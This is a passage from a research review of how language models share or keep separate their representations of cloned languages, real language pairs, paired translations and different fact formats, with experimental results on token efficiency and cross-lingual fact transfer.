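The higher ceiling therefore doesn't fully explain the change from 50/50 to 90/10. Outside tokens went from being slightly harmful to being worth about an eighth of a native token, which is still far from full sharing.

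The model's internal representations of the two clones also became more similar when the shares were unequal. The average cosine similarity between equivalent embeddings rose from 0.02 at 50/50 to 0.28 with unequal shares. (Schäfer and colleagues report the 0.28 for a 90/10 split in their main text but for 95/5 in an appendix.) Frequent tokens were the best aligned. In the tenth of the model's 12 layers, the similarity between representations of the same text in the two clones rose from 0.46 to 0.90. In the fourth layer, it was already 0.88 at 50/50, which again shows that a high cosine means little without a baseline.

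They also compared gradients. A gradient lists how training on a given text would change each parameter, so when the gradients for two clones point the same way, an update that improves the model in one clone also improves it in the other. The average similarity between gradients for the same text in the two clones was 0.07 at 50/50 and 0.53 at 90/10. Schäfer and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on English comprehension tasks in the first clone only, and accuracy in the second was clearly higher for models trained with more unequal shares.

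### Ten clones

Schäfer and colleagues then made ten clones. With equal shares, each clone had a token efficiency of about 1.7, compared with less than 1 when there were only two equal clones. The team suggests that limited capacity forces the model to share representations once it has so many copies to store.

When one clone made up half the text and the other nine split the rest, the rare clones' efficiency rose to about 3.6. Each performed better with 67 million tokens than it had with 120 million in the even mixture. The dominant clone also improved, and for both it and the rare clones, a token from another clone was worth 0.15 of one of their own.

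The even ten-clone run is also a useful check on the 90/10 result. In both runs, the clone under test supplied 120 million tokens and the rest of the data supplied 1,080 million. The only difference was how many clones made up the rest. Efficiency rose to 2.08 with one dominant clone and to 1.68 with nine equal ones. A large part of the rare clone's gain therefore doesn't require a dominant form, although the larger number of forms may itself encourage sharing.

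### Longer training and larger models

The gap between the even and uneven mixtures widened with more training. On twice the data, the rare clone's token efficiency at 90/10 exceeded 3. At 50/50, efficiency fell from 0.89 to 0.73 on twice the data and to 0.64 on three times the data. At 4.8 billion tokens, the 90/10 mixture gave lower perplexity on *both* clones than the 50/50 mixture, even though the rare clone had 480 million tokens instead of 2.4 billion.

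The same reversal occurred when Schäfer and colleagues enlarged the model to about 300 million parameters. Unequal shares helped more in both this model and an 11-million-parameter model than in the 85-million-parameter one. Scarce capacity might explain the benefit in the smallest model, but it can't easily explain why the benefit grew again in the largest. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that larger models generalise better.

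### Unequal at every moment, even in total

If a model shares more between forms when one dominates, developers could make each form dominant in turn. Schäfer and colleagues trained on a 90/10 split for the first half of training and a 10/90 split for the second, which gives 50/50 overall.

| Total tokens | Perplexity on the two clones, constant 50/50 | Perplexity on the two clones, 90/10 then 10/90 |
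|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 26.1 and 26.1 | 26.5 and 24.4 |
| 2.4 billion | 23.3 and 23.3 | 22.8 and 20.4 |
| 3.6 billion | 22.2 and 22.2 | 21.5 and 19.3 |

With 2.4 billion tokens or more, the schedule improved performance on both clones, but far more on the one that dominated the second half of training. Some of that difference may arise because the model had seen that clone more recently.

Switching completely from one clone to the other failed. When the model was trained on only the first clone and then only the second, its final perplexity on the first exceeded one billion. Spreading probability evenly over all 32,000 tokens would have given a perplexity of 32,000, so the model had learned to assign almost no probability to the first clone's tokens. Training on the first clone also hardly helped the model with the second. Its perplexity on the second clone was 31.4, worse than the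 25.3 of a new model trained on the same amount of text, possibly because the learning rate was already low when the second clone first appeared.

Keeping 10% of the text in the other clone was enough to avoid both problems. In the second half of the successful schedule, the first clone supplied only a tenth of the text, but the model's final perplexity on it was nearly the same as in constant 50/50 training. If the model had stored the clones separately, it would probably have forgotten more of the first.

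### Why a dominant form might help

Schäfer and colleagues suggest that a dominant form leads the model to reuse circuits, which are groups of parameters that perform one computation, such as comparing two numbers. In a 90/10 mixture, most updates come from the dominant clone, so the model builds circuits for that clone first. The rare clone supplies too few examples for the model to build a second set quickly, so the fastest way to lower the loss on that clone is to move its embeddings to where the existing circuits can use them. In a 50/50 mixture, both clones supply enough text from the start for the model to build separate circuits for each, and neither clone has a finished set that the model could reuse for the other.

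The gradient similarities fit this account, and so does the lack of any effect in word2vec, which has no shared layers. But word2vec differs from a transformer in many other ways. Schäfer and colleagues ask what would happen if word2vec had a shared layer, but leave this sharper test to future work.

They did not identify any circuit, and they did not disable the parameters that the dominant clone relies on to see whether performance on the rare clone drops. They measured gradients in finished models, so similar gradients could be a result of sharing as easily as its cause. It is also unclear when during training the clones' representations converge, although the account predicts that the rare clone's embeddings should start to align only after the dominant clone's circuits have formed.

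### English and French

Schäfer and colleagues repeated the experiments with English and French books. They used a separate 16,000-token vocabulary for each language and either kept the two apart or merged their identical entries, which creates anchors.

| Share of English/French | Token efficiency, separate vocabularies (English, French) | Token efficiency, merged vocabularies (English, French) |
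|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.85, 0.82 | 0.91, 0.88 |
| 90/10 | 1.00, 1.05 | 1.00, 1.27 |
| 10/90 | 1.10, 0.97 | 1.33, 0.96 |

The rarer language gained in every case, but much less than the rare clone did. With merged vocabularies, 120 million French tokens were as effective as about 152 million. By the formula above, an English token was worth only 0.03 of a French one. Tokens from the other language had a negative value at 50/50, so unequal shares mainly removed the interference and added very little help. At 90/10, the merged vocabulary accounted for most of French's gain.

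The representations did not become better aligned. Schäfer and colleagues fed the models 500 translated passages and compared the representations of matching tokens. With merged vocabularies, the two ratios differed by 0.02 or less in most layers, and in the eleventh layer the uneven model scored 0.08 lower. Gradient similarity was about the same for both ratios with separate vocabularies and slightly higher at 50/50 with merged ones. So the rarer language's gain here comes from something other than the closer alignment seen in the clones.

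The gain also shrank with longer training, until the rarer language's token efficiency fell below 1, whereas longer training had increased the gain among clones. One possible reason is that a language with only 120 million tokens benefits from anything general the model learns from the other language, such as how to track names across a passage. With more text in the rarer language, the model can learn these things from that text alone. Enlarging the model, by contrast, nearly doubled the rarer language's efficiency.

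The alternating schedule failed too. With merged vocabularies and 1.2 billion tokens, going from mostly English to mostly French gave perplexities of 28.9 for English and 19.3 for French, against 26.0 and 19.0 for constant 50/50 training. With three times the data, the gap for English was wider (25.1 against 21.8). English got worse during the mostly French half, whereas the first clone had held steady during the corresponding half. We would expect this if the French text did little to maintain what the model knew of English. Some four-stage schedules improved French but made English slightly worse, and none improved both.

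Schäfer and colleagues suspect that models this small rely on surface patterns, which clones share but real languages don't. They think larger models might share more of the texts' meaning across languages. They report no error bars, but two interchangeable clones in the even ten-clone run differed in perplexity by 0.2, which gives a rough idea of the noise. Most differences between clones are far larger than that, but some differences between English and French aren't.

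### Later and larger tests

The failure at 50/50 persists in much larger models. When Gaber and colleagues enlarged their model of two English copies from 360 million to 7 billion parameters and trained it on 140 billion tokens, facts learned in one copy still did not transfer to the other. Embeddings of equivalent tokens had a similarity of about 0.01 at both sizes. In the smaller model, giving both copies the same documents made no difference. Howe and Wingate likewise found that splitting the data evenly between clones made the model less efficient at every size up to about a billion parameters.

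Gaber and colleagues also tried giving equivalent tokens identical embeddings at the start of training. The fact-transfer score rose to 79. It would have been 100 had the embeddings stayed identical, so training at 50/50 pulled the copies partly apart, as well as failing to bring them together.

Both of these larger studies used only even splits, so the evidence that a dominant clone helps still comes from models of at most about 300 million parameters. How a 90/10 split would affect a 7-billion-parameter model is an open question.

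*Language Exposure Matters* (2026) varied the shares of three real languages in small models trained on amounts of text closer to what a child hears. With equal shares, the average score across the three languages was 46.23. For each choice of dominant language, at least one uneven mixture scored higher than this, and all five did when Dutch was dominant. Because several uneven mixtures were compared with a single even one, some were likely to score higher by chance, though chance is a weaker explanation for the Dutch result. The scores measure performance and don't show whether the languages shared representations.

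Other bilingual experiments are hard to combine with this evidence because researchers set the language shares for different reasons. *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* (2026) lists several that gave both languages the same token budget and others that gave more to the first language, to imitate a human learner. Most also left the overlapping vocabulary in place, so anchors could have produced any transfer observed.

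In *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested structural priming across languages, in which a sentence in one language makes the same grammatical construction more likely in the next sentence, in another language. They controlled the amount and order of training data in each language, but the effect still depended on which language came first. It was also less reliable for less similar languages. Uneven transfer between two real languages may therefore reflect the languages themselves rather than their shares of the training data.

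In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) found that a second language can change how a model represents English even when the two languages have equal shares of the training data. They trained 40 models of 310 million parameters, some on English alone and some on equal amounts of English and one of eight other languages. They then rotated the models' representations into alignment using 3,000 English words, and measured where 1,000 other English concepts fell between opposites such as *red* and *white*. The concepts' positions differed more between a bilingual model and an English-only model than between two English-only models with different random starting values.

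When both models were trained on the same amount of English, from the same documents, the median excess over this random variation was 0.16. When Mukherjee and colleagues matched the total length of training, so that the English-only model was trained on twice as much English, the median excess was 0.53. Ratio experiments have the same problem, since raising one form's share of a fixed total also reduces the amount of text in the other form. Token efficiency corrects for this in the clone experiments, but a plain comparison of scores between mixtures does not.

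## More forms and paired text: when separate copies persist

In Schäfer and colleagues' experiments, two equal clones interfered with each other, while ten equal clones slightly benefited one another. The number of forms therefore seems to matter even when no form dominates. Howe and Wingate, who call splitting "compartmentalisation", varied that number directly. They also tested the most obvious remedy for splitting, which is to show the model the same passage in two forms.

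The experiments started from English web text with a vocabulary of 16,384 tokens and made up to eight clones by shifting the token numbers. Training always used about 131 billion tokens in total, split equally among the forms, so with eight forms each got about 16 billion. The models had between 1.2 million and 984 million parameters, counting only one copy of the vocabulary. Extra forms enlarge only the embeddings and output vectors, not the layers between them.

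The 131 billion training tokens are between 6 and about 5,000 times what a standard rule for efficient training recommends for models of these sizes. Even with eight forms, a small model had plenty of text in each, so a shortage of text was not the reason if its loss stayed high.

### Slowdown

Slowdown is the number of training steps that a model trained on *c* forms needs to reach a given loss, divided by the number that a model trained on one form needs. If text in one form helps equally with all the others, the slowdown is 1. If the forms share nothing, the slowdown is *c*, or more if the copies also compete for capacity.

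Howe and Wingate do not convert slowdown into token efficiency, but the two are easy to connect. Suppose a single-form model needs *N* tokens to reach the loss. A model with *c* forms and slowdown *s* needs *sN* tokens, of which *sN/c* are in any one form, so

$$\mathrm{TEff}=\frac{N}{sN/c}=\frac{c}{s}$$

For the eight-form model with a fivefold slowdown, this gives 8/5.0 = 1.6, compared with 8 for full sharing. Some sharing took place, because the model predicted each form better than it would have from that form's text alone. By the formula used for the clone experiments, a token in another form was worth about 0.09 of a native one, close to the value for ten equal clones. Converted the other way, the token efficiency of 0.89 for two equal clones corresponds to a slowdown of about 2.2, which is worse than no sharing.

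A slowdown applies only to the loss at which the researchers measured it, because models trained on several forms levelled off at a higher loss than single-form models. At 14.7 million parameters, the final loss was 3.93 with one form and 4.09 with two, raising perplexity from about 51 to 60. More forms raised the loss further.

### A shared solution exists

Howe and Wingate showed in two ways that a high final loss did not mean the layers were too small to handle several forms.

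In one experiment, every form started with the same embeddings, copied from one form before training began. The copies could then change independently during training. These models matched the single-form model's loss throughout training at all four layer widths tested.

They also took a finished single-form model, duplicated its embeddings and output vectors to make two, four or eight forms, and trained it a little longer. The loss jumped, then returned to the single-form level within about 2,000 steps, compared with a million steps for the original training. Some of the jump is unavoidable because, with eight identical output vectors for every word, the model at first spreads its probability over eight copies. This adds ln 8, or about 2.1, to the loss until the model learns to stay in one form.

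The same layers can therefore handle eight forms with almost no penalty. But ordinary training from random embeddings doesn't reach that solution, even with far more text than such models normally get.

Fact-transfer experiments by Gaber and colleagues suggest that starting both copies of English from identical embeddings is less stable than the loss implies. This start gave a transfer score of 79 out of 100, which rose only to 85 when both copies also contained the same documents. Facts can transfer less well between copies while the model's average loss hardly changes.

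Gaber and colleagues also tied only a fraction of each embedding, so that two equivalent tokens shared some numbers while the rest could differ. The score was 8.6 with 20% tied and 82.7 with 50% tied. Somewhere between 20% and 50%, the shared part becomes large enough for the model to use it for both copies.

### Paired text

Paired text seems like a natural way to link equivalent forms. Howe and Wingate placed a passage in one form directly before the same passage in another, and marked the sequence as a translation with a special token at the start. They varied the share of these sequences from none to 75%.

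Every model also added a learned vector to each token's embedding to indicate the token's form. Because this vector identifies the second passage's form, which the model could not otherwise predict, the second passage is fully predictable from the first. A loss near zero on the second passage therefore means that the model has learned to translate.

All the models learned to translate almost perfectly, but with few forms, their loss on ordinary single-form text didn't improve. With eight forms, it improved only once paired sequences made up about half of the data. This was also true of the billion-parameter model.

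A model can translate between clones without sharing much else between them. It only needs attention to find the token at the corresponding earlier position and a conversion table to output that token's counterpart. Predicting how an English sentence continues draws on what the model knows about grammar and the world, and translation doesn't require the model to keep that knowledge in one place for both clones. This is a plausible reading of the result, but Howe and Wingate did not look for the conversion table inside their models.

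Paired text also uses up training data. If half the sequences are pairs, a quarter of all tokens repeat what the model has just read. This repetition was acceptable here because text was plentiful.

Two experiments with real languages used paired text at a larger scale. In *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, Leino and Tiedemann (2026) trained four models of 1.4 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, 80% English and 20% Finnish. Sentences joined to their translations made up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the text, depending on the model. For all four models, 5% of the text came from the translation datasets, so a difference in subject matter could not explain the results.

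The finished models were nearly indistinguishable. A correlation measure that ignores rotations and rescalings of the representations peaked at about 0.7 in all of them. Of 132,096 neurons, 3,448 responded clearly to English in the model trained without pairs, compared with about 3,200 in the models trained with any amount of them. Pairs may have sped up sharing in roughly the first fifth of training, but the model without them caught up.

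Small amounts of paired text also failed in the artificial forms, but the English–Finnish model already had well-aligned representations without pairs, which left less room for pairs to improve the alignment. This may be because its languages shared a tokeniser and some names, or because stray translations remained in the web text. Leino and Tiedemann stopped at 5% because many languages lack enough good translated text for more, so they did not test the share of about half at which the effect appeared in the artificial forms.

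Machine translation can supply that much paired text. For *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on English documents and their French or Swahili translations. They joined each document to its translation for one model and kept the same documents separate for the other. On tests of language understanding in English and French, the two models' scores never differed by more than 1.64 percentage points, and neither model was consistently ahead.

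Huang and colleagues then measured how well each English–French model predicted a fixed passage, either alone or after its translation. The model trained on joined documents gained more from the translation but predicted the passage worse without it. It had become better at using a translation in its context, much as Howe and Wingate's models had, but no better at either language.

Adding 20 billion tokens of ordinary training at the end corrected this. The resulting models predicted single-language text better than models trained in either way throughout, and still gained more from a translation than the model trained on separate documents. At 120 billion tokens, they scored 34.0 on English–French translation, against 19.3 for the model trained on separate documents, on a 0-to-100 scale of overlap with human translations. Average understanding scores were nearly the same in English and French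 (47.8% against 47.7%) and slightly higher in English and Swahili (50.1% against 49.4%).

Part of the improvement may come from the learning rate, which the added stage raised again and then lowered, while the comparison models kept their original schedule. Running the two stages in the opposite order also improved single-language prediction, which would be surprising if the benefit came only from adjusting to unpaired text.

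### Weight decay and a reward for similarity

Howe and Wingate did not use weight decay in their standard runs. This common technique shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, which penalises redundant parameters and so might favour a single shared copy. They tested five strengths of weight decay, up to 0.2, on models with 14.7 million parameters.

Weight decay lowered the minimum number of forms at which paired text had an effect from eight to six. With eight forms, it strengthened the existing effect. With six, the effect appeared only when 75% of the data was paired and the weight decay was at least 0.1. With five, weight decay made no difference at any share of paired text.

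They also rewarded similarity directly with a contrastive objective. For a batch of *n* passages in two forms, they averaged the representations in the fourth of eight layers over each passage, giving vectors $h_i$ and $h'_i$. To the usual prediction loss they added a term of the form

$$L_{\mathrm{align}}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(h_i,h'_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(h_i,h'_j)/\tau)}$$

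averaged over both directions. The term is small when each passage is much more similar to its own counterpart than to the other passages in the batch. The constant τ, set to 0.1, controls how sharply the term penalises close competitors.

With 32 passages in a batch, this objective closed about 84% of the gap to the single-form loss for eight forms and 83% for six. It closed 26% for four forms and none for two.

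The failure with two forms is partly due to small batches. Adding passages to a batch makes the matching harder, so the model has to align the forms more precisely. The remaining gap for two forms fell from about 0.15 to 0.13 with 128 passages and to 0.09 with 512, a reduction of roughly 43%. Changing the weight of the term a hundredfold had almost no effect. Two forms are harder to unify than eight, but the difference is smaller than it appeared from the first figures.

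Gaber and colleagues tried similar objectives on English and Arabic, and their fact-transfer score rose only to 2.5. Likewise, in von Rad and colleagues' models, the consistency of factual answers between languages with the same script mostly stopped changing after 2 billion tokens, while the languages' representations kept becoming better aligned throughout training.

### Why more forms might help

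Paired text, weight decay and the contrastive objective all work better with more forms. Howe and Wingate offer no explanation for this pattern.

Limited capacity, the explanation suggested for the ten clones, may not explain this change. The shared layers of the billion-parameter model have nearly 150 times as many parameters as those of the 14.7-million-parameter model, yet both models needed about half their data in pairs before eight forms began to merge. If a lack of room drove the change, the larger model should have needed a larger share of paired data. The researchers tested only a few shares, so they could have missed a moderate difference.

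The number of translation directions might also matter. Eight forms have 8 × 7 = 56 directions, and a model could learn a conversion for each. If it translates through a common representation, it needs only 16 conversions, one into and one out of that representation for each form. With two forms, there are only two directions, but a common representation would take four conversions. By this count, a common representation needs fewer conversions only with more than three forms. This could help explain the threshold for paired text, but not why the contrastive objective also works better with more forms, since that objective doesn't train the model to translate.

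When the total amount of text is fixed, adding forms also leaves less text for each. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) separates these factors in a toy setting, where small transformers switch from one way of inferring the current task to another as the number of tasks grows. The drop in data per task caused the switch, not the number of tasks itself. Wider models switched later. Whether the same holds for forms is unknown. A simple test would be to increase the number of forms while keeping the amount of text in each constant.

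In the extreme case, a model never sees the same encoding twice. Schäfer and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models can still learn a language to some extent under these conditions. The model cannot learn a separate copy for each form, because no form appears more than once.

Howe and Wingate's training settings make all of these thresholds uncertain. Their learning rate was a tenth of the peak rate that Leino and Tiedemann used for a model of 1.4 billion parameters, and a low rate may keep a model close to the solution it finds early. Their models also read only 64 tokens at a time, which gives little context for matching one form's words with another's. Neither setting can fully explain the failure with two forms, because Gaber and colleagues used higher learning rates and 2,048-token contexts and still found no transfer between two copies of English. Nobody has repeated the runs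 with six or eight forms using higher learning rates and longer contexts.

Most of the results also come from single runs. Howe and Wingate point out that the trends are consistent across settings and model sizes, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. That consistency is weaker evidence for the exact position of a threshold. Because every form had an equal share, we don't know whether a dominant form would reduce the amount of paired text required.

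### English and Chinese

To check for compartmentalisation in real languages, Howe and Wingate trained models of 87 to 620 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Chinese Wikipedia. Some models used one vocabulary for both languages, and others used a separate set of token numbers for each. The two kinds of model had similar losses, and the difference between them shrank during training. Both took longer to learn English than a model trained on English alone.

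Howe and Wingate conclude that small models learn the two languages almost separately early in training. The comparison supports this only if the models with separate vocabularies share nothing between the languages, which the experiment did not check. English and Chinese have few tokens in common, mostly digits, punctuation and Latin-script names, so separating the vocabularies removes little overlap. The runs lasted only 5,000 steps, and the larger models were the most undertrained.

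### Biographies and questions

The same fact can also appear in different formats within one language. Howe and Wingate invented 15,000 people and presented their birth dates, birthplaces, employers and other details both in short biographies and in question-answer pairs. Each detail had ten phrasings in each format. A model with 35 million parameters was just large enough to learn most of the biographies. The table gives average recall over three runs.

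| Training data | Recall in biographies | Recall in questions |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies only | 83.8% | – |
| Both formats, separate vocabularies | 51.5% | nearly 100% |
| Both formats, one vocabulary | 18.8% | nearly 100% |

If the model stored each fact once and used it in both formats, adding questions should not have hurt the biographies. Instead, the formats competed for parameters, and questions took capacity away from biographies. Howe and Wingate attribute this to questions being less ambiguous than biographies, since a question names the person and the detail just before the answer and so gives a clearer training signal.

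Using one vocabulary made the competition worse, even though it turned every word into an anchor. Separate vocabularies blocked transfer between the formats, with recall across them near zero, but also seem to have protected some capacity for the biographies. Shared tokens therefore don't guarantee shared storage. The fall from 83.8% is harder to interpret because a model that splits its training between two formats also sees fewer biographies.

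Similar gaps occur in large models trained on ordinary text. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) followed 230 facts through the training of a 7-billion-parameter model, using six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. In 48% of the 1,031 cases where the model had learned a fact in one format and could handle a second format in general, it failed on that fact in the second format. A 32-billion-parameter model did no better.

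They also found small sets of neurons and attention heads that mattered for one fact in one format. In one set of tests, switching off such a set cut accuracy on that fact in that format by 29% to 89%, but changed accuracy on the same fact in other formats, or on other facts, by at most 8%. They searched specifically for components with this property, so finding them does not rule out a shared store as well.

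A model may also have stored a fact that it can't retrieve. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models had encoded nearly all the facts tested, and that many of their errors were failures of recall. Letting the models reason before answering corrected a substantial fraction of these failures.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated storage from retrieval in an experiment with invented countries and capitals. They first trained one model on a set of facts in five formats and another on the same facts only as plain statements. They then trained both on 1,000 new facts, all as statements, and both models could complete those statements almost perfectly. When prompted with a list entry such as "– Capital of X:", a format neither had seen in training, the model trained on five formats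 gave the right capital 97.7% of the time and the other model never did.

The statement-only model had still stored the facts. Replacing its internal state just before the answer with the state produced by an ordinary statement raised its accuracy on list entries from zero to 96%. Earlier practice with currencies in a second format raised accuracy on list entries to 90%, and practice with deliberately wrong capitals raised it to 64%. The models given this practice learned a way of retrieving facts that they could then apply to facts they had read in only one format.

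## When the form predicts the content

In the cloned-language experiments, texts were assigned to clones at random, so all the clones covered the same subjects. Real forms differ in what people use them for. For example, Spanish texts mention Madrid more often than German texts do, and a model that recognises Spanish can use this to predict the next word. Blum and colleagues examined whether such a link between form and content leads a model to split concepts.

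### Facts in two artificial languages

Their models learn where and when invented people were born and died. The answers come from lists of 100 cities, 20 birth years and 30 death years. Each language is a set of sentence templates made of random words, usually with five templates for each kind of fact. In one dataset, *Luke Dunn hat Aust meet V from Wh Edmonton* means that Luke Dunn was born in Edmonton. People, cities and years have the same names in both languages, so they act as anchors, which most of the cloned languages lacked.

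The researchers state some facts in every template of both languages. They assign each remaining fact to one language and hold back at least one of that language's templates for it. In the in-language test, the model completes the fact in a held-back template. In the cross-language test, it completes the fact in the other language's templates. In both tests, the model has already seen the template in training with other facts. The researchers vary the share of facts that appear in both languages from 0% to 30% and keep the training set the same size.

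The models have about 2 million parameters. Making them ten times smaller or larger mattered little.

### An early fork in training

To see how models came to recall facts well or badly across languages, Blum and colleagues compared their representations at the token just before the answer. Two of the models learned the same facts, half in each language, but one saw 8% of the facts in both languages and the other saw 30%. For a time early in training, the first model grouped sentences mainly by language, whatever fact they stated. The second model grouped them by fact, and only this model went on to answer every cross-language question correctly. Grouping by language was strongest in the lowest layers, and the same trend appeared in dozens of other models.

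The unification score measures how far a model avoids this grouping. Let *X* be the representations of one fact's wordings in one language, *Y* those of its wordings in the other, and sim the average cosine similarity between two sets. The score is an average over facts:

$$U=\mathbb{E}_{\text{facts}}\left[\frac{\mathrm{sim}(X,Y)}{\mathrm{sim}(X,X)}\right]$$

If wordings of a fact have a similarity of 0.8 within a language and 0.6 across languages, the score is 0.75. Scores based on activations had a correlation of 0.97 with cross-language recall, and scores based on gradients had a correlation of 0.94.

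Some of this correlation may reflect the share of facts that appeared in both languages, which differed between runs and was closely related to recall. The score was still useful for choosing between models. In repeated draws from 110 training runs, picking the run with the highest score worked about as well as picking by a small cross-language test. The score can't be used alone early in training, because an untrained model's representations vary no more across languages than within them, which gives it a score of about 1. When choosing a checkpoint, the researchers therefore multiply the score by in-language accuracy.

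### Informativeness and extractability

Blum and colleagues explain splitting with two properties of a form. Informativeness is how much the form helps predict the content, and extractability is how easily the model can identify the form.

Informativeness can be written as the mutual information between the language *L* and the answer *A*:

$$I(L;A)=H(A)-H(A\mid L)$$

Here *H* is uncertainty in bits. Suppose Bern and Madrid are the only two answers and are equally common overall, which gives 1 bit of uncertainty. If Bern accounts for 75% of answers in one language and 25% in the other, knowing the language reduces the uncertainty by 0.19 bits, to 0.81 bits. If both cities are equally common answers in each language, knowing the language doesn't reduce the uncertainty at all.

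Once a model knows a fact, the person's name and the kind of event determine the answer, and the language adds no information. Before then, the model can use the language to guess. Earlier theoretical work found that neural networks learn features in order of how much variation in the data they explain, so they separate plants from animals before birds from fish. On this view, a form that is both informative and easy to recognise shapes the representations before the model has learned the facts. The effect persists after the language stops being useful for prediction. When the languages differed strongly in their answers, the share of variation in the representations that language explained rose quickly and then fell, but it stayed higher than in a model with balanced content.

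The same reasoning might explain why birth and death years transferred perfectly between languages in one model while cities did not. Even when answers are drawn at random from the same list, some will appear more often in one language by chance. For a given number of facts, the mutual information this produces is roughly proportional to the number of possible answers minus one, so it would be about five times as large for 100 cities as for 20 birth years. Years may also be easier simply because there are fewer of them.

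### Changing each property separately

Blum and colleagues tested informativeness by adding single-language facts that made a dataset's content more or less balanced. Cross-language recall was consistently worst when the content was imbalanced. Balancing helped even when no fact appeared in both languages.

Balanced content can therefore produce some of the effect that researchers usually credit to paired text. A paired fact puts its answer into both languages, so adding pairs also makes the content more even. This may be one reason paired text had so little effect on two artificial copies of English, which already had the same mix of content.

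To test extractability, the researchers changed the tokeniser. Their usual tokeniser makes every word a token, so the model can identify the language from a single template word. With a character-level tokeniser, it has to combine several characters first. The researchers compared two character-level versions of the same data, one with all templates in lower case and one with the second language's templates in capitals. At every share of paired facts, the lower-case version had better cross-language recall.

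Adding more templates also helped. In these runs no individual word marked the language, so the model had to work out which templates belonged together, which gets harder as the number of templates grows. Ten times as many facts or ten times as much training did not help.

The capital-letter test mixes two effects, because putting one language in capitals makes it easier to recognise but also removes the letters that the two languages' templates share. Gaber and colleagues help to separate these effects. They replaced each Arabic word with an English one while keeping Arabic grammar and word order, so that "The small boy used a dictionary" became *used the boy the small dictionary*. In a second version, they shuffled which English word stood for which Arabic word, and in a third they only spelled the Arabic in Latin letters. The table gives their fact-transfer scores out of 100.

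| How the second language is written | English–Arabic | English–Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Native script | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| English words with the same meaning | 12.6 | 23.3 |
| English words from a shuffled dictionary | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Latin letters | −0.3 | – |

In the last three rows, a single token indicates the language much less reliably than in native script, but only the version that preserves meaning helped much. Hiding the form is therefore not enough, although a model could still recognize the shuffled text from a few consecutive words.

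A recognisable form also doesn't have to block transfer. Gaber and colleagues gave the translated Arabic words their own tokens, which shared 99% of their embedding values with the matching English tokens. The score was 10.5, close to the 12.6 for fully merged tokens. For two copies of English, the score was 99.0 when matching tokens shared all but one of their 960 embedding values. Transfer seems to depend less on whether the model can identify the form than on how much of the representation the form takes up, which is closer to what Blum and colleagues' theory describes.

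### Do the cloned languages fit?

Two equal clones seem to contradict this account. Models keep them separate even though their content is balanced, which means the form doesn't predict a text's subject. The form may still predict which vocabulary comes next, which could explain the separation. The rest of this argument is an inference from the published results, since neither Blum and colleagues nor Schäfer and colleagues tested it.

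Imagine a model that predicts the next word as well as any other but ignores which clone it is reading. It has to divide each word's probability between the two copies. If one clone has a share *r* of the text, the best division follows the shares, and the extra loss per token is

$$H(r)=-r\log_2 r-(1-r)\log_2(1-r)$$

Ignoring the form adds 1 bit of loss per token at a 50/50 split, which doubles perplexity. At 90/10 it adds 0.47 bits, which raises perplexity by about 38%. A model gains about half as much from tracking the form when one clone dominates, and Schäfer and colleagues found more sharing in that case. The argument also fits their duplicate-token experiment, in which each token's copy was chosen by coin toss. Tracking the form gains nothing there because the forms of earlier tokens don't help predict the form of the next, and the copies' embeddings became similar.

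The results with ten clones fit this argument less well. With equal shares, ignoring the form raises the loss by log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits per token, more than three times the increase with two clones. If this increase alone drove splitting, ten equal clones should share less than two, but they shared slightly more. Giving one of the ten half the text lowers the increase to 2.6 bits, and sharing rose, as expected. So this increase could help explain the effect of the ratio, but something else must explain the effect of the number of forms.

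Also, the calculation shows only that a model benefits from tracking the form. The model could track it with a small part of each representation, as it apparently did when all but one of the embedding values were tied, and share the rest. Why ordinary training doesn't produce this solution at 50/50 remains unexplained. A direct test would hold the ratio constant and vary how well the form predicts the next vocabulary, for example by switching clones at different intervals within a text.

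### Shared vocabulary and scripts in larger models

Blum and colleagues looked for signs of extractability in four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. For each pair of languages, they ran about 2,000 translated sentences through the model's tokeniser and measured how many tokens the two languages had in common. They compared this overlap with how consistently the model answered factual questions in English and the other language. The correlation averaged 0.69 and ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 across models.

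Languages with many tokens in common also tend to share a script, related words and names with the same spelling, so the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of extractability. The correlation also doesn't hold for every language. When questions were grouped by the language they came from, vocabulary overlap explained 69% of the variation in cross-language accuracy for Spanish but less than 1% for Japanese and Chinese.

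A harder test uses facts written about mainly in one language. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) takes 384 questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages and translates the questions into the other 11. One question is who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. Here language and content are almost as closely linked as they can be, assuming that a missing Wikipedia article means the fact is also rare elsewhere in that language.

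Among the best models of early 2025, GPT-4o carried over to other languages 67.0% of the facts it knew in the original language, and Gemini 2.0 Pro carried over 65.0%. Open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters carried over between 17% and 40%. In one family of models, transfer stopped improving much beyond 14 billion parameters, even though larger models knew more facts. When Goldman and colleagues put the source passage in the prompt, still in its original language, Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 94% of all the questions correctly. Since the model could read a fact in one language and answer in another, the main difficulty was recalling the fact.

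Transfer was much better between languages with the same script. Indonesian, which uses Latin letters, did as well as the European languages in the test, though it is unrelated to them. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, tested five reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. After they accounted for the model, the source language and reading ability in the language of the question, a shared script raised the chance of a correct answer by 12 to 13 percentage points. Neither a shared language family nor asking in the source language itself made a significant difference.

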